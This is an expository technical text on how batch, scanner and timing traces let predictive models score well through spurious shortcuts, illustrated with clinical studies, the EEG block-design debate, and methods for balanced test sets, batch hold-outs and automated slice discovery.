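The hour of the order can be a sound predictor of death without causing it. The order time is an event time, so the hospital will have it when it makes a prediction, and it reflects a doctor's judgement that may not appear elsewhere in the record. The association should hold within the same hospital as long as its habits stay the same.

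Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that a model has no reason to ignore information it can infer about a scan, such as who ordered it and why, because radiologists want to know this too. They also expect models that use such information to fail at other sites, and they count the same hospital at a later date as another site.

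As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 patients a year have a test at 4 am because a doctor is worried, and 15% of them die within three years. The hospital then moves routine tests for 5,000 other inpatients to 4 am, and 5% of those patients die within three years. Now 400 of the 6,000 patients tested at that hour die, or 6.7%, but a model trained on the old records still puts their risk at 15%. The old records contain no sign of this change. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at those two hospitals, and that its developers should update it as practices change.

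The model can also change the medical practice it learned from. Lasko and colleagues warn of feedback loops when a model uses decisions to order tests as predictors. For example, if a high score prompts a doctor to order more tests, the extra tests can raise the score again even though the patient is no sicker.

The figure of 118 of 174 comes from comparing timing with the results of one type of test at a time. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, and a full panel of results would predict survival much better than a single result. Their source had no dates of death and relied mainly on matching patients to a national death register, which misses some deaths. Some test results also vary over the day for biological reasons, so the hour of a test doesn't reflect hospital routine alone.

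Two studies from 2026 try to separate the patient's condition from the doctor's suspicion. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which complications doctors will newly record within two years. Tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the work-up that leads to it, so they scored the model again after excluding complications recorded in the first 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. With a 90-day gap, the AUC fell from 0.697 to 0.696 for death and by 0.062 for bacterial infections. The model predicted all eight groups of outcomes better than chance at every gap. A suspicion that led to a diagnosis within weeks therefore cannot explain the whole score, but the check would not catch a doctor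 who has been testing one patient more often than another for years.

*Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* accounts for how much testing intensive-care patients with sepsis received. The index combines up to 23 laboratory items. After adjustment for how many of these had been measured, each 0.05 increase in the index was still associated with about 15% higher odds of death. The association remained but was weaker, at about 9%, when the index used the same ten items for every patient.

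### A change of record system in intensive care

Agniel and colleagues deliberately gave their models the timing of measurements, but intensive-care models often receive it as a by-product of how developers handle missing values. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used a common method that carries the last value forward and adds two inputs for each measurement, one for whether staff took it in that hour and one for how long ago they last took it. With 181 laboratory and bedside measurements, this makes 543 inputs per hour, two thirds of which describe when staff measured something.

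Nestor and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. To protect privacy, its curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Researchers who use the public version therefore cannot train on earlier patients and test on later ones, and they usually split the data at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained restricted access to the true year of care for 21,877 stays. They used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and, separately, whether the stay would exceed three days. They left out stays shorter than 36 hours so that at least 12 hours lay between the prediction and the outcome.

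In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. For each test year from 2003, Nestor and colleagues trained models on all earlier years. A model tested on the first patients in the new system had therefore learned to use item 211, which was now always empty, and its training data had no entries for item 220045.

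Experts then grouped the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts and converted them to common units, so both heart-rate codes fed one input. For predicting death, the table shows the largest fall in AUC from the first test year to any later one. A random forest averages many decision trees, and the LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for sequences.

| Model | 181 raw items | 68 clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
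| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For long stays, the random forest's largest fall shrank from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic alternatives worked less well. Compressing the raw items into 68 statistical components gave lower scores than using the items directly. Grouping items by matching their written descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. More training data did not quickly restore performance either. Only the GRU-D, which models missing values explicitly, began to recover, after about two years of records from the new system.

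Most of this did not show up under a random split. On the raw items, the random forest scored 0.82 when both systems were in the training and test sets, but averaged 0.76 on future years. With the clinical concepts, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

The falls do not show that the models had used the record system to predict death, because a model that depends on item 211 would fail after 2008 even if patients in both periods had been equally likely to die. That failure would be drift rather than a batch shortcut. The study is relevant to import batches because the items reveal the period. Nestor and colleagues mention in a footnote that anyone can recover the split between the two systems from the data, even though the public dates are scrambled. If a developer took most deaths from one period and most survivors from the other, a model could separate them by checking which codes were empty.

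Grouping items by meaning removes that trace, and it loses little information when two codes measure the same thing. It would not remove differences in how often staff measure something. For instance, recordings of one kind of blood pressure became much more frequent in 2004 without any change of system. The groups also apply only to this database, so another hospital's experts would have to draw up their own.

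### What a hip X-ray reveals about the hospital

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays that a New York hospital group had taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 machines. About 3% showed a fracture. They used a neural network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers, and fitted simple models to those numbers. They wanted to test whether the image alone could predict a fracture, five facts about the patient (such as age and a recent fall), and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the case.

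All 20 could be predicted better than chance.

| Predicted from the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Scanner model | 1.00 |
| Scanner manufacturer | 0.98 |
| Whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority | 0.79 |
| Hip fracture | 0.78 |

Of the continuous variables, the year of the scan was the easiest to predict from the image, and the predictions accounted for 39% of its variation. Researchers have since predicted acquisition dates from mammograms too. The X-rays differed mainly because of the scanner, so a network that summarises an X-ray in a few numbers will tend to keep information about the scanner and may well lose a thin fracture line.

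Fracture rates varied by machine and by kind of order. Of the 19 other variables, 15 were associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the remaining four were associated with it on at least one machine. Hospital process data alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image. Adding the image to the process data did not improve the prediction.

### Building a balanced test set

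These figures show that the image model could have inferred fracture from the scanner and the type of order. To find out whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and chose about as many without one, so that the two groups were similar in scanner, type of order, age and other variables. In this set those variables no longer predict fracture, so a model that relies only on them should score 0.5.

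A balanced set drawn from the invented payments data at the beginning would keep all 4,000 frauds, 3,080 of which have a stamp in the loading hour, and add 3,080 legitimate payments from that hour and 40 from each of the other hours. The one-line rule would then flag 77% of both the frauds and the legitimate payments. Its AUC would drop from 0.864 to 0.5, while that of a model that recognised fraud from the payment itself would not drop.

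With 19 variables an exact match for every patient is impossible, so Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's distance, which averages the differences over all the variables:

distance = average over variables of d,

where d is the difference divided by the range for a number, and 0 or 1 for a category that agrees or disagrees. Take a fracture patient aged 80, on scanner A, with a priority order, in a dataset where ages span 80 years. A candidate aged 76 on scanner A with an ordinary order has a distance of (0.05 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.35. A candidate aged 60 on scanner A with a priority order has (0.25 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.08 and is the better match, despite the age gap. The procedure takes the closest unused image for each fracture in turn.

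Badgeley and colleagues built four sets of this kind, each with slightly over 400 images, and scored the same image model on all of them.

| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| All test images, no selection | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

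The random selection serves as a control. It raises the share of fractures from 3% to 50%, as the matched sets do, but the AUC hardly changes, so the later falls come from the matching. The last AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which includes 0.5, the AUC expected by chance. Matching on age and sex, which a careful team might think of first, would have revealed almost nothing.

A drop in accuracy on a matched set does not always prove that a model used a shortcut. People who resemble fracture patients in age, weight and recent falls may also have hips that are harder to tell apart from broken ones, so a sound model could lose some accuracy on them, though it should not lose all of it. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 on both a random selection and the fully matched set.

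We cannot tell from that comparison what protected the Adelaide model. It had about twice as many training images as the New York model, a fracture rate of 12%, and labels that were partly checked by hand. A separate network also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint first and kept it at a much higher resolution. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was somewhat easier to pass. The cruder New York model learned from 572 images with fractures, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and its labels came from software that read the radiologists' notes. The researchers wanted to compare many models quickly, not build the best one. The 0.52 therefore applies to this model and not to fracture detection in general.

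Researchers can also balance only the variables that the hospital recorded. If staff positioned patients with suspected fractures differently without recording it, the matched groups could still differ in position, and the model could score well by detecting that difference. The largest public collections of X-rays lacked the scanner and process data, so their users could not run this test.

The associations can do harm even in the same hospital, where they might persist. A radiologist who knows that the patient is 80 and has fallen will treat the model's score as new evidence, though it may partly reflect the same age and fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, which could account for the overlap. The patient variables alone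 gave 0.79, so the image score still improved predictions, although double counting reduced the accuracy.

### Brain recordings made one class at a time

The hospital's habits overlapped only partly with the diagnosis in the hip X-rays, but class and recording time overlapped completely in a well-known experiment on brain activity. The experiment used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

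Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues describe the procedure in a later defence of the work, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). Six people looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes. They saw all 50 photographs of a class in a row, for half a second each, then a blank screen for ten seconds before the next class. The experimenters divided the classes over four sessions, with rests in between.

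EEG signals drift slowly, partly because of changes in the skin, so two recordings made seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. Each person saw each class in a single run of 25 seconds, so each class had its own stretch of drift. The team put 80% of the photographs in the training set and 10% in the test set. If the split was random, about 95% of the test photographs came directly before or after a training photograph of the same class. The network could have classified a test recording correctly by matching it to the most similar training recording.

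Li and colleagues tested this explanation by showing photographs from different classes in random order, the same precaution as processing blood samples in random order. They then deliberately mislabelled every photograph with the block of time in which it had appeared. Each block now contained a mixture of objects, so the labels were unrelated to what the photographs showed, and a network could beat chance only by recognising when a photograph had been shown. Palazzo and colleagues quote these results alongside their own.

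| Recordings and network | Classes in blocks, true labels | Random order, block as label |
|---|---|---|
| Li's recordings, Li's network | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Li's recordings, the 2017 network | 16.0% | 17.4% |
| Palazzo's recordings, Li's network | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo's recordings, Palazzo's newer network | 22.0% | 8.9% |
| The same, with all six people pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |

In Li's recordings, networks recognised a meaningless block about as well as they recognised a class. In Palazzo's, they were clearly worse at recognising blocks than classes, though still above chance. All rows but the last are averages over networks each trained on one person's recordings.

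The original team conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that they had inadvertently used unfiltered EEG in 2017 and that slow drift had inflated the 83%. With only the fast activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second, the 2017 network scored 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%. Palazzo and colleagues consider it unlikely that such fast activity carries information about slow drift. This is a reasonable argument that the drift itself does not explain these scores, but the pattern of fast activity can also change slowly over a session, for example as someone's muscles tense or an electrode loosens, and a filter that removes slow waves would not remove that change.

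Palazzo and colleagues also offered a new test, reasoning that a network that recognised time should assign the EEG from a blank screen to the class just before or just after it. Guessing would do so 5% of the time, and the networks did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time. They take this to mean that the effect of time is negligible. The test is weaker than it looks, because the networks were not trained on EEG from people looking at a blank screen. If such EEG differs enough from the training data, a network could assign it to the wrong class even if it recognises the block whenever there is a picture.

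In their reply, Palazzo and colleagues repeated the random-order experiment on six people, with 25 photographs per class, and trained their networks on the true labels. Every network scored between 2.1% and 3.0%, which is chance, including the one that had reached 48.8% when each class had its own block.

They attribute this to the design, arguing that random order suppresses the brain's response to each picture and that long sessions make people inattentive. They put the original sessions at about four minutes, compared with about 11.5 minutes for their own random session and more than 23 minutes, without reported breaks, for Li's. Li and colleagues also reported no eye tracking to confirm that people were watching. These are fair objections to treating a failure in random order as proof that EEG contains nothing about the object, but they are not evidence that the network recognised objects.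 When every class has its own block, class and time cannot be separated, just as cancer and running order could not be in the later ovarian spectra.

Palazzo and colleagues also argue that pooling data from several people protects against the problem, since drift differs from person to person. They tested this by deliberately contaminating their data with a strong pattern over time. Pooling cut the accuracy of Li's network on the block design from 66.8% to 8.7%. But the networks that combine all the electrodes from the first layer, including both the 2017 network and the newer one, kept scoring well on the pooled data. Pooling therefore does not protect the network behind the claim of about 50%.

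Both sides agree that time inflated the 2017 result but disagree about how much of the result would remain without it. Palazzo and colleagues say in their reply that the experiments on both sides are small and need further examination. They also wrote it without access to Li's code. A better design would show each class in several short blocks at different times and keep whole blocks for testing. It would retain some of the stronger response that Palazzo and colleagues expect from blocks, and recognising a block from the training set would no longer help. The 2017 recordings cannot be split this way because each person saw each class in only one block. One could instead train on five people and test on the sixth, as long as the class order differed between them.

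### Whether explanation methods reveal an unsuspected shortcut

The balanced test set and the random order require someone to suspect the scanner or the block. Explanation methods are meant to help without that suspicion, by showing which part of an input drove a prediction. For an X-ray, the explanation is usually a coloured map of the pixels that mattered most.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert a user that a model relied on an artefact the user did not know to look for. They planted artefacts in training images so that they knew which models relied on them. They tried methods that score each part of the input, methods that measure how sensitive a model is to a named concept, and methods that rank the training examples by their influence on a prediction.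 None was effective when the artefact was unknown, and they did worst when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The methods that score parts of the input also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use.

Timing traces are often hard to see. If a newer scanner gives every image slightly more contrast, the trace is in every pixel, including those of the hip joint. A saliency map that highlights the joint would then look reassuring whether the model had detected a fracture or the added contrast. Reliance on a metal marker at the edge of the film would be much easier to notice, because a radiologist knows there is no bone there to fracture.

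Explanations work better when the inputs have names and the user knows what to expect of them. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted death from pneumonia. In 2015, researchers applied a method whose reasoning people could inspect, and saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The researchers could spot the problem because asthma was a named input and its effect contradicted medical knowledge. A high weight on an early patient number would not contradict anything doctors know, so someone would have to ask where the numbers came from.

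Even then, it was not clear what the finding meant. The researchers proposed correcting the weight for asthma by hand. Lasko and colleagues think this misses the real problem, which is that the model correctly predicted survival under usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who would survive if sent home.

In the cancer study by Lübberstedt and colleagues, the model's predictions had a plausible medical explanation, but its score partly reflected which group of patients the records came from. The researchers hid one laboratory measurement at a time to see which ones the predictions depended on, and the results agreed with what doctors know about each complication. But for the spread of cancer to other organs, the AUC was 0.73 over all patients, 0.61 among those with myeloma and 0.64 among those with ovarian cancer. Lübberstedt and colleagues explain that one common form of spread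 affected 27.5% of the ovarian group and 1.2% of the myeloma group, so telling the diseases apart improved the score over all patients. A doctor already knows which of the two cancers a patient has, and the researchers had to score the groups separately to see how much of the 0.73 came from that distinction, because the explanation did not show it.

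## Scoring the model separately on each batch and subgroup, from 2018

Developers can score a model separately on each import batch, as Lübberstedt and colleagues did with their two groups of cancer patients. A subgroup scored on its own is called a slice. To analyze slices, developers need a record of which slice each row belongs to, but they don't need to understand how the model works.

To score each batch separately, developers need a record of which batch each row came from. For every row, they should store the source, the import job that wrote it, the import time and the event time, and use these four columns only for evaluation, not as model inputs. The difference between the two times is the delay between an event and its import, which is near zero for live payments and long for frauds that investigators confirmed later. If someone merges the batches without keeping the job's name,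 developers have to reconstruct it from server logs or from traces such as empty fields.

### The payments rule, batch by batch

The one-line rule from the payments example flags any payment stamped between 02:00 and 03:00. The table scores it on each import job.

| Rows | Frauds | Legitimate | Frauds flagged | Legitimate flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded live | 960 | 96,000 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.5 |
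| Nightly job | 3,040 | 0 | 100% | none to flag | undefined |
| All | 4,000 | 96,000 | 77% | 4.2% | 0.864 |

Among live rows the rule's AUC is exactly 0.5, as it would be in live use. To see where the 0.864 comes from, recall that an AUC compares pairs of one fraud and one legitimate payment. Some pairs come from the same batch and others from two different batches, so

overall AUC = w × AUC within batches + (1 − w) × AUC between batches,

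where w is the share of pairs from the same batch. All legitimate payments are live, and so are 24% of the frauds, which makes w 0.24. The other 76% of pairs set a nightly fraud against a live legitimate payment, and on these the rule has an AUC of 0.979. The sum is 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.979 = 0.864. All the rule's apparent skill therefore comes from differences between batches.

The result depends on choosing the right slices. If the nightly frauds came from all countries in the usual proportions, the rule would have an AUC of 0.864 in every country, and a developer who sliced only by country would be reassured by the consistent scores.

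### What to report for a batch with one class

AUC can't be calculated for the nightly job because the batch contains no legitimate payments to compare with the fraudulent ones. Software may return an error or silently skip the batch, which would hide the most informative rows in the dataset. Developers can instead report the share of rows the model flags at the threshold it will use live. This is the share of fraud caught in a batch of positives and the false-alarm rate in a batch of negatives.

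They can then compare rows with the same label across batches. The rule catches 100% of nightly frauds and 4.2% of live ones. For a model that outputs scores, the equivalent comparison is an AUC with nightly frauds as the positives and live frauds as the negatives. A model that scores both kinds of fraud alike gets 0.5. The rule gets 0.979, so it separates nightly frauds from live frauds exactly as well as it separates nightly frauds from legitimate payments.

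A gap like this can have a harmless cause. Investigators may mostly confirm large, obvious frauds, which any good model would catch more often, so the developers should compare frauds of similar size and type before concluding that the model has recognised the job.

### Intervals, and the number of slices

A slice score is an estimate from limited data, and the rarer class usually determines how precise it is. For a model with no skill and no tied scores, the standard error of the AUC is

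√((P + N + 1) / (12PN)),

where P is the number of positives and N the number of negatives. If the company holds back a fifth of its data, the live slice has 192 frauds and 19,200 legitimate payments, so a 95% interval around 0.5 extends about 0.04 either way. A slice with 20 frauds and 2,000 legitimate payments has an interval of about 0.13 either way, and adding more legitimate payments would barely narrow it.

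For other models, developers can use the bootstrap. They draw rows at random from the slice, with replacement, until they have as many as the slice contains, then recompute the score. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the scores. If a customer or patient has several rows, developers should draw customers or patients instead of individual rows and include all the rows for each one drawn, because related rows carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

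Testing many slices produces false alarms. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, calculate that eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false positive when nothing is wrong. For 100 independent tests the chance is over 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 slices, each interval must extend 3.5 standard errors either way instead of about two. For a handful of import jobs that the developers listed in advance, the correction widens the intervals only a little, and the gap between 0.864 and 0.5 would easily remain statistically significant.

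The problem is worse when developers choose slices after looking at the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a study of how to audit language models for failures, treats slice-finding methods as sources of candidates and requires a separate validation step. A developer can do this by searching for slices in one half of the test data and scoring them on the other half. The correction then needs to cover only the slices scored on the second half.

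### Holding out a whole batch

Scoring by batch measures how a finished model performs on batches that were in its training data. A stricter test trains a new model on all batches but one, tests it on the batch left out, and repeats this for every batch. A trace peculiar to one training batch cannot help the model on the batch left out. Olivetti and colleagues tested their ADHD classifier this way, leaving out one research site at a time.

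Developers should compute the AUC within each held-out batch and then average the results. If they pool the predictions before computing it, differences between batches can affect the score. The uncertainty of the average depends partly on the number of batches. For example, if each batch is a hospital, five hospitals give only five AUCs to average, however many patients each hospital has.

To expose the rule, the payments company has to treat every record the nightly import job ever wrote as one batch and hold them all out together. If it held out one night's import at a time, together with that day's live payments, the rule would again score about 0.864, for the same reason that a split by date would not expose it.

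With two processes, the company can train on live rows, where the stamp is useless for predicting fraud, and check how many of the 3,040 nightly frauds the model catches, but it cannot do the reverse because the nightly job contains no legitimate payments. When every batch holds a single class, as in the 2017 brain recordings, developers cannot use a single batch to test whether the model separates the classes. They could hold out a positive batch and a negative batch together, but this helps only if the remaining positive batches do not share a trace with the held-out positive batch.

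If some batches are mixed, the developers can train and test within those. The payments company would have to discard 76% of its fraud cases to do this, but differences between jobs would no longer affect the score. If no batch is mixed, the developers need new data, such as a few hundred positives that arrive through the same route as the negatives. Until they have it, they have no sound estimate of live performance.

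### Failures that an average hides in the new setting

A model can score well on average on a held-out batch and still fail on one group within it. Researchers often find that models that do better on data like their training data also do better in a new setting, and take this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can result from averaging over dissimilar cases.

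Their method, OODSelect, looks for subsets of the new data where the pattern breaks down. The researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to another, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an account from their institution, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They then looked for examples that the models with the highest accuracy in the first setting tended to get wrong in the second. They set aside the examples that models misclassified most often, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for the effect of a shortcut.

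Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital had a high average at a second hospital but were the worst models for up to 75% of its patients. Across the datasets, this share ranged from 6% to 75%. Models that improved overall diagnosis did worse on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest) or conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs).

These percentages come from a search designed to find such reversals, so they show how much an average can hide, not how often a typical model fails. The method also needs labelled data from the new setting, which a team often lacks before release. The study does not concern import batches, but its result also applies to the held-out batch, so developers should score subgroups within it, especially those whose share of positives differed most in training.

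### Searching a table for weak slices

In the methods described so far, developers choose the slices. With 30 columns of ten values each, there are 300 slices defined by one condition and 43,500 defined by two, so several groups have automated the search.

Slice Finder, the system that Chung and colleagues built, defines a slice by conditions such as "country is Germany and sex is male". It compares the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) inside the slice with the average outside it, and applies two tests. Welch's t-test asks whether chance could explain the difference. The effect size measures how large the difference is relative to the spread of the losses:

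effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Both tests are necessary because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a big enough dataset.

Slice Finder starts with all slices defined by a single condition. It queues those with a large enough effect size, biggest slices first, and tests them for significance. It reports the slices that pass. It then adds a second condition to slices that failed the effect size threshold or the significance test, then a third, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user requested. It never subdivides a slice it has already reported. Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data into separate groups and so cannot report two problem slices that overlap.

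Slice Finder uses a procedure called alpha-investing because the number of tests the search will run isn't known in advance. The procedure starts with an allowance for false positives, uses some of it on every test and adds some back after every discovery. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a set fraction of the expected number of all discoveries.

Chung and colleagues tested the search by flipping half the labels in random slices. On artificial data, the full search located these slices more accurately than the decision tree, and both did much better than clustering similar rows. Accuracy was lower on US census data, partly because the search also reported slices where the model did poorly before any labels were flipped, and these counted as mistakes. Searching a sample of 1 in 128 rows recovered most of the slices found in the full census data.

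They also ran Slice Finder on a set of card payments that included 492 frauds. One slice it returned consisted of 98 payments for which a variable called V14 lay between −3.69 and −1.00. The data's publishers had anonymised most column names, so a user could not tell whether such a slice reflected a kind of purchase or a way of importing records. Identifiers cause another difficulty, because when a categorical column has too many values, Slice Finder keeps the most frequent ones and groups the rest as "other". Serial numbers treated this way would lose the order that reveals the batch, so developers should divide them into ranges first.

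### An exact search

Slice Finder can stop before it has seen the worst slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also object that its refusal to subdivide reported slices may hide smaller ones with much larger errors. SliceLine guarantees the highest-scoring slices under a single formula:

score = α × (error in slice / error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (all rows / rows in slice − 1).

The errors are averages per row, and α sets how much weight they get relative to the size of the slice. The whole dataset scores zero, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero. The published pseudocode gives α a default of 0.5, but some algebra shows that no slice can then score above zero, because the formula reduces to

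score = ½ × (all rows / rows in slice) × (share of all errors in slice − 1),

and the share cannot exceed 1. Users therefore need a higher α.

SliceLine avoids checking every combination by calculating the best score a slice could have. Suppose the overall error rate is 5% and a slice must have at least 1,000 rows. Payments from one country contain 40 errors, and payments to one merchant contain 90. Payments that meet both conditions can contain at most 40 errors, so their error rate is at most 40 in 1,000, or 4%. This is below the overall rate, so the combination cannot score above zero. SliceLine discards it, along with every combination that adds further conditions to it, without checking them against the data. It also discards combinations that must be too small and those that cannot beat the best slices found so far.

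By default, the minimum slice size is 1% of the rows or 32 rows, whichever is larger. This speeds up the search and guards against chance findings, but it can exclude a batch that would reveal the problem. In the KDD Cup data, for example, the range of patient numbers with 18 cancer patients and three healthy ones would be too small in a table with one row per patient. *AutoSlicer* (2022) and *HiBug2* (2025) describe searches that also skip small slices. Developers who know their import jobs should score the model on each job's rows, however few there are.

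The same search works on images if someone has described them in a table. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to descriptions such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden from view. The table could also include columns for import job and scanner.

### Searching images without a table

Without such descriptions, the search has to find groups in the images themselves. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps. First, a network trained on images and their captions, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network gives similar embeddings to an image and a phrase that describes it.

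The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups. For each image i, with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the fit maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

A group fits well if its images look alike and share a label and a prediction, as false alarms do. Raising γ gives the kind of error more weight relative to appearance.

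In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then searches a user-supplied list of phrases for the one closest to the result. A group of birds photographed against the sky might yield "sky". Domino could not name "images from the older scanner" unless the list included that phrase. *AttributionScanner* (2024) adds that the approach can backfire when the images differ greatly from those used to train the embedding network.

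Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a planted weak slice. Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They scored identification by the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belonged to the planted one. Domino also ranked the correct name first in 35% of cases. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers prefer this measure of identification because a search may split or merge the planted slices, making it hard to measure how much of each one it found. A high score on ten examples therefore doesn't mean the method found the whole slice.

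Some of the test cases resemble a batch shortcut, in that the label was correlated with another property and the model relied on that property. In these cases, a much cruder method, sorting the images into correct positives, correct negatives, false alarms and misses, did better than Domino's mixture model. This is plausible because such a model raises false alarms when the property appears without the label and misses cases when the label appears without the property. The tested model's own embeddings also came much closer to the performance of CLIP's, since a model that relies on a property has to represent it. A developer who suspects an import batch can start with these simpler tools.

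### How well the searches do in independent conditions

In most real datasets, nobody knows all of a model's weaknesses, which makes it hard to test methods for finding them. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore generated simple pictures of shapes and deliberately mislabelled certain combinations in training, such as squares with circles. The models got almost everything right except those combinations. The researchers then repeated the experiment with photographs. The table gives the average share of planted weaknesses that each method found.

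| Method | Generated shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The results were worse on photographs than on shapes, even though the researchers had relaxed the criterion. For shapes, at least 80% of a reported group had to belong to the planted weakness, and the reported groups had to cover at least 80% of it. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The methods generally did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged separate weaknesses into one group, and most did worse when a weakness was more specific. A dataset assembled from many imports could easily lead to weaknesses that are both numerous and specific. PlaneSpot's lead calls for some caution because it was the researchers' own method.

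Several of the same researchers then tested whether people could use the output. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object. The students described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers checked each description on other photographs that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

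Among the descriptions that could be checked, 73% of those for Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for random samples of the model's errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino in the earlier benchmark, so success at recovering planted weaknesses may not predict how useful a method is to people.

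A group that is easy to describe can also mislead. Student descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that may recognise 90% of zebras photographed with people. A search that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the model always fails on them. Three students saw each group, and all three described the same thing for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The study was small and used everyday photographs, so specialists might do better with data they know. But its procedure applies directly to batches. Once someone suspects that the model fails on images from 2014, the next step is to score it on all images from that year.

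### Language models that name and build slices

Newer methods use language models to propose or apply the descriptions. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) let a user write a criterion in ordinary language, and a language model selects the rows that meet it. They report that this produces accurate slices at low cost. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind the errors, then collects the images that lack those attributes.

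People still have to check the groups. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to reduce that work, which chooses the errors to show an annotator, who confirms whether they belong together. On several slices of toxic comments, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available information about which comments belonged to the slice.

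Comparisons between these methods often use better information than a user would have. For example, *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives HiBug2 the true concept labels instead of labels from a vision-language model. This tests the search separately from the labelling, but someone with unlabelled images also has to label them accurately.

A language model can sort hospital notes by whether they mention a fall, or payments by whether the merchant's name is in capitals, but it cannot tell which import job loaded a payment unless the job left a trace in the text. Using a stored job name takes less work and is more reliable, though a language model may help to find formatting patterns that nobody recorded.

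### Why a search for errors can miss the batch

All these searches look for slices where the model does badly. Plumb and colleagues planted weaknesses by mislabelling training images, so the models made visible errors on them. But a model that uses a timing shortcut gets the rows that carry the trace right until it is deployed.

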